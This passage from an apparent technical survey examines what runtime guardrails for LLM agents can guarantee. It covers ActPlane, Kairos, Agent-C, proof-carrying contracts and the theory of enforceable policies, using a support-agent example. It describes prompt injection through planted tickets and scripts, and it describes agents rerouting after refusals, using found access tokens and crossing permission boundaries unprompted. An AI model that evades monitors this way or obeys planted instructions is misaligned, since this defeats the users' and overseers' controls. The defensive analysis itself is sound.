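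| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Data labels at the tool-call level | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from catching violations inside scripts and other files. The three guardrails on tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden behind ordinary-looking commands.

ActPlane's explanations mattered as much as its position. Without them, it still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent usually received only a generic error and failed to correct itself. The full version also disrupted almost a quarter of the compliant sequences, nearly always because a language model had written the rule too broadly.

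In a separate benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, using rules a language model had written from the task descriptions. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 unsafe cases it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a service, such as a database update. A fraudulent refund resembles the last kind, because the money moves inside the payment company's system.

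ActPlane caused only a small slowdown. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of an agent's recorded actions and 6.5% to the much heavier job of compiling the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the increase stayed below 8.4%.

### Missing hooks in Linux

ActPlane blocks operations through Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks in the Linux kernel where developers can attach security policies. Kernel developers placed these hooks by hand, and *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) looked for places they had missed.

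The analysis treated each sensitive object, such as a file or network socket, as unchecked until a hook had examined it. It followed the object through the source code and reported an error if the object could reach a sensitive operation while still unchecked. It reported 524 errors across four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Excluding functions that only initialised or counted objects reduced the total to 126.

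At least one error was a real vulnerability, which Linux developers fixed. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel checked the file, then looked it up again before locking it. An attacker could swap the file in between, so that the kernel checked one file and locked another. The analysis also found that some operations the kernel started itself, such as saving a crashed program's memory to a file, skipped checks that an ordinary program's writes would go through.

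The same researchers also built tools that test hooks while the kernel runs, which they describe in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002). Such tests cover only the operations someone thinks to try. They would probably have missed the locking error, because ordinary programs don't swap files at that moment. guardscope's 15 actions have the same limitation, which is a good reason to read the source code as well.

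Edwards and colleagues also note that hooks deep inside the kernel are faster and more secure than a check at the boundary where programs call the kernel, but that it is harder to verify that the hooks cover everything.

### Kairos: holding actions at the boundary

*Kairos* avoids this difficulty by using a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, as its isolation layer. This leaves the monitor only three channels to control: one for the files in the working folder, one for the network, and one for the user's instructions and the agent's answers. The monitor treats an action the same way whether it came from a tool call or a script. It also decrypts network traffic, so it can inspect the contents of requests as well as their addresses.

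Kairos can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision. In the paper's main example, an agent setting up a project follows an outside guide that tells it to install a script. The script will run whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block useful work. Kairos handles this one in stages:

1. It keeps the new script in a temporary copy of the folder that only the agent can use, and the agent continues working.
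2. The agent commits its code, which runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, and Kairos refuses.
4. With this evidence, Kairos discards the script.

Network requests are harder to defer. Kairos can hold a request that changes something, such as a refund, and give the agent a stand-in response. But if the agent needs the real response, as when it fetches a web page, Kairos has to decide immediately whether to allow the request. Unlike SoundGate, Kairos doesn't need the tool's cooperation.

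The company's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. Kairos refuses any action that the policy explicitly forbids. It allows an action if the values that direct it, such as a recipient or a command, match values from a trusted source and the policy lets the data go to the action's destination. It sends all other actions to a language model or a person for a decision, but neither can override a refusal.

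The researchers tested Kairos on three benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. One of them, AutoDojo, repeatedly rewrites its instructions to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
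| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Deferral kept the agent useful. A stricter version of Kairos that refused every doubtful action allowed about as many attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Even with deferral, Kairos reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed during an attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos was holding.

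Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 to each network request. The language model that decided deferred cases added more overhead, increasing token use by 17.7% on ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 33.6% under attack.

None of these benchmarks tested the virtual machine's boundary. Their tools are simulated inside a single program, so the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for Kairos. The adapter supplied the tool's name and arguments, which the real boundary doesn't provide, so the results measure how well Kairos decides when it has more information than usual. Kairos's coverage depends on the three channels being the only ways out of the virtual machine.

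Kairos also deliberately leaves some things unchecked. It logs traffic to the model provider but always releases it. In the shop, that traffic would include the hosted web search at step 6 and any embedding requests to the same provider. Kairos also doesn't try to stop harm that comes only from the text of a reply, such as revealing another customer's address at step 12.

The planted ticket could still cause an undeserved refund. If the shop's policy treats customers' messages as trusted, a refund using the order number and amount the customer typed would contain only trusted values. Kairos would release it, even if the ticket had led the model to skip the order lookup.

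## What can a guardrail guarantee when it sees only some steps?

Wherever the shop puts its guardrail, the guardrail will miss some of the support agent's steps, but it can still guarantee that some rules hold. A refund limit holds as long as the guardrail checks every refund, even if it never sees a ticket search. A rule about what the agent may do after reading a ticket is harder to guarantee because it depends on both the reading and the later action. Between 2000 and 2013, computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this difference for monitors attached to ordinary programs.

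### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider showed that any rule it can enforce must have three features:

- One run is enough to determine whether the program broke the rule, without comparing it with other possible runs.
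- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Rules with these features are called safety properties, which informally means they require that some bad thing never happens. "No refund above $100" is a safety property. "Every customer who deserves a refund eventually gets one" is not, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive. A guardrail that works by stopping steps can therefore block a refund that shouldn't be issued, but it can't make the agent issue a refund that a customer deserves.

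One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program at any attempt to send a message. Schneider pointed out that this works only if the monitor recognises every way to read a file and every way to send a message, including those deep in the system.

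Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider gives the counterexample of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Later summaries sometimes omit this distinction. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), for instance, describes Schneider's result as showing that the enforceable rules are exactly the safety properties.

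Agent guardrails can do more than stop a run. A hook that denies a tool call removes one action and lets the agent continue, and other hooks can rewrite or add actions. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked how much these extra powers extend what a monitor can enforce. They set two standards for a monitor. Soundness requires every run it outputs to obey the rule, and transparency requires it to preserve the meaning of runs that already obeyed.

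The strictest version of transparency requires a monitor to pass on each action of a legitimate run unchanged before considering the next. Under this requirement, if the program can attempt actions in any order, monitors that can suppress or insert actions enforce the same rules as monitors that can only stop the program.

Inserting actions does help when an unnecessary one is harmless. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket, either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing one, the monitor inserts a ticket check. If she would have shown it later anyway, she ends up showing it twice, which is allowed.

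The shop could use the same idea by having its guardrail look up the order before every refund. If the agent has already looked it up, the second lookup adds only a fraction of a second, so it doesn't matter whether the guardrail saw the first. Missing a step matters only when the precaution takes a lot of time or effort, such as approval by a member of staff.

### Steps that a monitor can observe but not stop

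Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divided a program's actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. Two of their examples show why this matters:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can observe both and block logins until enough time has passed. It can enforce this rule.
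- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time. If no delivery comes, the clock breaks the rule, and the monitor can't stop the clock. It can't enforce this rule.

In general, a rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action that the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient if a computer can determine whether a partial run can still comply, and if a run that hasn't started counts as compliant.

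A hook that only observes ticket searches is therefore enough to enforce a rule against emailing outsiders after reading a ticket, provided another hook can block the emails. But in Basin and colleagues' model, the monitor receives every action, including those it can't prevent, whereas the shop's fixed retrieval pipeline reports nothing to the tool hooks.

### Two runs that look the same

Suppose the shop adopts a rule that after reading a past ticket, the agent must get staff approval before emailing anyone except the current customer. The rule treats past tickets as untrusted because any customer could have written them. It exempts replies to the current customer because staff would otherwise have to approve most of the agent's work.

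Suppose also that the harness adds a past ticket to the prompt only if it is similar enough to the customer's question, and that the guardrail has hooks on tool calls but not on retrieval. No guardrail in this position can enforce the rule without also obstructing legitimate emails. The proof compares two runs:

1. In run A, the retriever finds no similar ticket. The agent looks up the order and proposes an email to the courier. This email complies with the rule.
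2. In run B, the retriever adds a past ticket to the prompt. The agent looks up the same order and proposes the same email. Sending this email without approval would break the rule.
3. The guardrail has received the same order lookup and the same proposed email in both runs.
4. Its decision can depend only on what it has received, so it must make the same decision in both runs.
5. If it allows the email, it permits a violation in run B. If it blocks the email or asks for approval, it obstructs a legitimate email in run A.

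A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because its input would still be identical in the two runs. Randomizing the decision wouldn't help either, because the probability of allowing the email would be the same in both. Tran-Truong and colleagues use the same form of argument to prove that DelegateGuard can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret.

In real runs, the steps a guardrail sees often contain clues about the steps it doesn't see. For example, an email that repeats a sentence from an old ticket suggests that the agent has read that ticket. But an attacker who plants a ticket can use it to tell the agent to write an ordinary-looking email, so the guardrail can't rely on such clues.

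Suppose the agent writes 200 emails to outsiders in a month, 50 of them after reading a ticket. The table shows what different guardrails would do.

| Guardrail | Emails sent without a required approval | Needless approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval unseen, allows every email | 50 | 0 |
| Retrieval unseen, asks for approval of a random half | about 25 | about 75 |
| Retrieval unseen, asks for approval of every email | 0 | 150 |
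| Retrieval observed | 0 | 0 |

If each approval takes two minutes, the 150 needless ones take five hours. Asking every time is worthwhile if an unapproved email does the shop more harm, on average, than three needless approvals. This is a form of Schneider's observation that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, which also blocks some acceptable runs.

The difficulty is that the guardrail can't detect whether the agent has read a ticket. If the harness added a ticket to every prompt, all 200 emails would need approval, so the guardrail could request it each time without a hook on retrieval.

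### Making the read visible

Wrapping the retriever as a function tool removes the ambiguity. In run B, the guardrail receives a ticket search and its results before the email, and in run A it doesn't. The guardrail can use Schneider's two states, switching to "ticket read" when a search returns a ticket and requiring approval for emails after that. The hook should pass the search results to the guardrail, because a search that finds only the shop's own refund policy shouldn't change the state.

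The remaining assumption is that ticket text can't reach the model any other way, such as through an old function or a saved note. Each additional route creates a new pair of runs that look the same to the guardrail, so the proof applies again. The guardrail can't test this assumption from the events it receives, so the shop has to enforce it another way, such as by giving the index's password only to the wrapper.

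The guardrail may also miss the violation itself, even when its state is correct, if the agent can send email by running a shell command instead.

### Why coverage is not a probability

Suppose a guardrail checks 80% of harmful steps and stops 95% of those. By the earlier formula, it stops 76% of all harmful steps. This is a reasonable forecast if the share of harmful steps on covered paths stays fixed, as it might when the agent makes honest mistakes.

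An attacker who knows the system can choose the path with the lowest detection rate, so that rate is the one that matters. It is zero if any usable path is uncovered.

An agent that reroutes after a refusal also lowers the figure. Let *ρ* be the share of blocked attempts that the agent then completes on an uncovered path. The share of harmful steps that the guardrail really prevents is

0.80 × 0.95 × (1 − *ρ*)

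This is 76% if the agent never reroutes, 38% if it does so half the time, and zero if it always does. Repeated attempts can also get past a guardrail on a path it covers. If a detector catches each attempt with 95% probability and its errors are independent, it catches all ten of ten attempts only about 60% of the time. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a denied request doesn't work. In one DelegateGuard test, the model proposed a transmission again after a denial, and the monitor denied it again.

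Agents sometimes cross such boundaries without being told to. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents small software projects that each contained a boundary. In one type of project, the approved web address refused the agent's request, but the documentation also listed an older address marked as not to be used. In another, an expired credential sat beside a more powerful access token. A third type contained a planted instruction. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

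The agents attempted a crossing in 5 of 90 steps when they ran behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. Without the gate, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused three of them. The agents in the gated and ungated runs had different instruction files, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Some crossings also followed a planted instruction instead of a refusal.

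In five runs without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project, and the token reached the service every time, even with the gate running. Presumably the gate checked the address each request went to but not whose credentials it carried.

These rates suggest that *ρ* is small when nobody is attacking, though the sample is small and covers only a few agents. The shop could use a figure like 76% to estimate losses from mistakes, but for attacks, a list of uncovered paths is more useful than any percentage.

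### Agent-C: rules about the order of tool calls

Some recent systems offer guarantees backed by mathematical proof or automated reasoning, but each guarantee depends on assumptions about coverage. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. In one example, a shop's agent may retrieve an order's details only after it has identified the customer by email address and confirmed that the order is hers.

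Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls so far with their arguments, their outputs and selected facts about the tools' state. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
2. It translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, checks whether the extended trace complies.
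4. If it does, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Agent-C raised rule compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. With open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

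The 100% applies to rules about tool calls, and every action those rules govern in τ-bench is a tool call. If the shop's harness pasted tickets into the prompt, the trace would not show that the agent had read them. Agent-C could still enforce "look up the order before any refund" perfectly, but with "no email after reading a ticket" it would face the same dilemma as any other guardrail.

Agent-C offers a way to fill such a gap, because its rules can query facts that aren't in the history of calls. For example, one rule checks whether a refund would go to the payment method used for the order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule when a customer insisted on a refund to a different account, even though its instructions contained the policy. If the shop's retriever recorded which conversations had received a ticket, a rule on the email tool could query that record. The retriever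 would then need no hook, but the shop would have to trust it to record every read.

Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as closing a file after opening it. Schneider's limit applies to these rules. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it can't guarantee that the model will ever close the file.

### Guarantees that don't depend on what the agent reads

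*Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids the problem by using rules that concern only the agent's effects. The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox whose tools are the agent's only connection to the outside world. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, and the call runs only if the proof is correct.

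In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent downloads an email telling it to send the passport to another address. It tries to obey but can't prove that this address is on the approved list, so the Airlock rejects the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

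The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds for every agent, including a malicious one. It does rely on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and accurate descriptions of what the tools do. For example, if a payment tool's description left out a fee, the agent could prove that it was within budget and still overspend.

The shop can borrow this approach without the formal proofs. It could replace the rule about emails after ticket reads with a rule that the agent may email only the customer and the courier named on the order. A guardrail can check this at the email tool alone, even if it can't see retrieval. This rule is less flexible, though, because the agent could no longer email a supplier even in a conversation where it had read no tickets.

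A rule about recipients also doesn't control what an email contains. A planted ticket could still lead the agent to send another customer's address to the courier. The travel example avoids this problem by never showing the agent the passport's contents. The shop could similarly remove names and addresses from tickets before indexing them.

### Ruling on a read without its content

A guardrail can also base a guarantee on the fact that a read happened, without judging the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this for agents that fix a plan of tool calls before they read anything untrusted. In Dongol's model, the agent must get a monitor's permission before each untrusted read. The monitor receives the name of the source, such as an inbox, but not the text. It can refuse the read, or allow it and withdraw some of the agent's tools.

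Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker who plants instructions can learn nothing about the user's data beyond what the reference agent reveals. An assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, because the plan itself discloses the calendar.

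When an agent first reads untrusted content, a fence permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. Dongol's main result is a proof that a fence makes every plan relatively secure against an attacker who observes the agent's outgoing messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the results.

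If a guardrail withdraws the agent's sending tool only after the agent has read an email and then a secret, the agent can first follow an instruction planted in the email and send the secret out. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret isn't safe either, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

Dongol's work is also relevant to how the shop should handle approvals. If staff approve the email tool in general, a planted instruction can trigger a different email first and use up the approval. The harness then sends the attacker's email and denies the one staff meant to approve. Having staff approve the exact recipient and text prevents this.

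A fence can make an agent useless for some tasks, and relative security doesn't measure this loss. For example, an agent that loses its sending tool can't reply to an email it has read, but neither can the reference agent. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses everything satisfies relative security, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

The theorems also depend on seven assumptions about how a company deploys the agent. The table applies these assumptions to the support agent with its original fixed pipeline.

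| Assumption | What it requires | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | The model can't skip or change steps of the plan | fails, because the model chooses the steps |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | fails for hosted web search |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | fails at step 4 |
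| Silent denials | The attacker can't detect that the monitor refused a request | depends on what the reply reveals |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | plausible |
| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted text | fails if the agent saves notes about tickets |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | fails if the plan treats the archive as trusted |

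If the shop wrapped the retriever so that the monitor had to allow each search, it would satisfy the third assumption for tickets, even without a detector for planted instructions. The shop still couldn't claim Dongol's guarantee, which doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call or systems with several agents. It would need a version of the support agent that committed to its steps before reading any tickets.

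Relative security concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover an undeserved refund. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the fence theorem to actions. An agent meets the paper's new standard, relative integrity, if an attacker can make it do only what some untrusted input could make the reference agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains planted text. If the text makes the agent pay a different person, the agent still passes, because an invoice naming that person would have had the same effect on the reference agent. If the text makes the agent send a second payment, it fails, because no untrusted input could make the reference agent do that.

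If the shop's plan lets an old ticket determine whether to issue a refund, a refund caused by a planted ticket could meet the standard. The shop would have to fix that weakness in the plan itself.

### A coverage statement for the support agent

The shop can write a short statement of what its guardrail covers. Suppose it has wrapped its retriever and billing agent as function tools, so the support agent writes every reply. It has also stopped both agents from saving notes between conversations. It keeps the hosted web search only for conversations about payment faults.

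| Part of the statement | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Steps checked directly | **Step 2:** a filter removes card numbers from the customer's message before any other step uses it. **Steps 7 and 8:** every refund by either agent requires an order lookup, and staff must approve any refund that takes the total for an order above $100. **Step 12:** a check looks for other customers' addresses in the reply. **Emails to outsiders:** after a ticket read, staff must approve the exact recipient and text. |
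| Steps checked outside the conversation | **Step 1:** the indexing job scans each ticket and removes names and addresses. |
| Steps modelled indirectly | **Step 4:** the search tool's hook scans the tickets and records that the agent has read them. **Step 10:** a hook checks the request to the billing agent and its result. |
| Steps unseen | **Step 3:** no check examines the embedding, which the shop computes on its own machine. **Steps 5 and 9:** no check examines the assembled prompt. **Step 6:** the provider runs the web search. **Step 11:** no check examines the billing agent's model calls, only its tool calls. |
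| Failure behaviour | If the refund or email check breaks, the action doesn't run. If the reply check breaks, the reply goes to staff. If the record of ticket reads is unavailable, the email check assumes that the agent has read one. |

The web search brings in untrusted text that the guardrail can't observe, so the email check treats every conversation that includes this tool as if the agent had already read a ticket. Staff will approve some emails needlessly, but only in conversations about payment faults. The refund limit applies to the total for each order because otherwise two $90 refunds on the same order would pass.

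This design supports two guarantees:

- **Refunds:** the agents can't refund more than $100 on an order without approval, whatever they have read. This assumes that only the refund tool holds the payment company's key and that the agents can't alter the check or its record of earlier refunds.
- **Emails:** after reading a past ticket or gaining access to web search, the agents can't email an outsider without approval of that exact email. This assumes that the email tool is the only way to send email, that the search tool is the only way for tickets to reach either agent, and that both agents' actions count towards the same record.

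The refund guarantee is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on observing what the agents read. Neither guarantee covers false replies, addresses that the reply check fails to recognise, or an undeserved $60 refund that follows a genuine order lookup.
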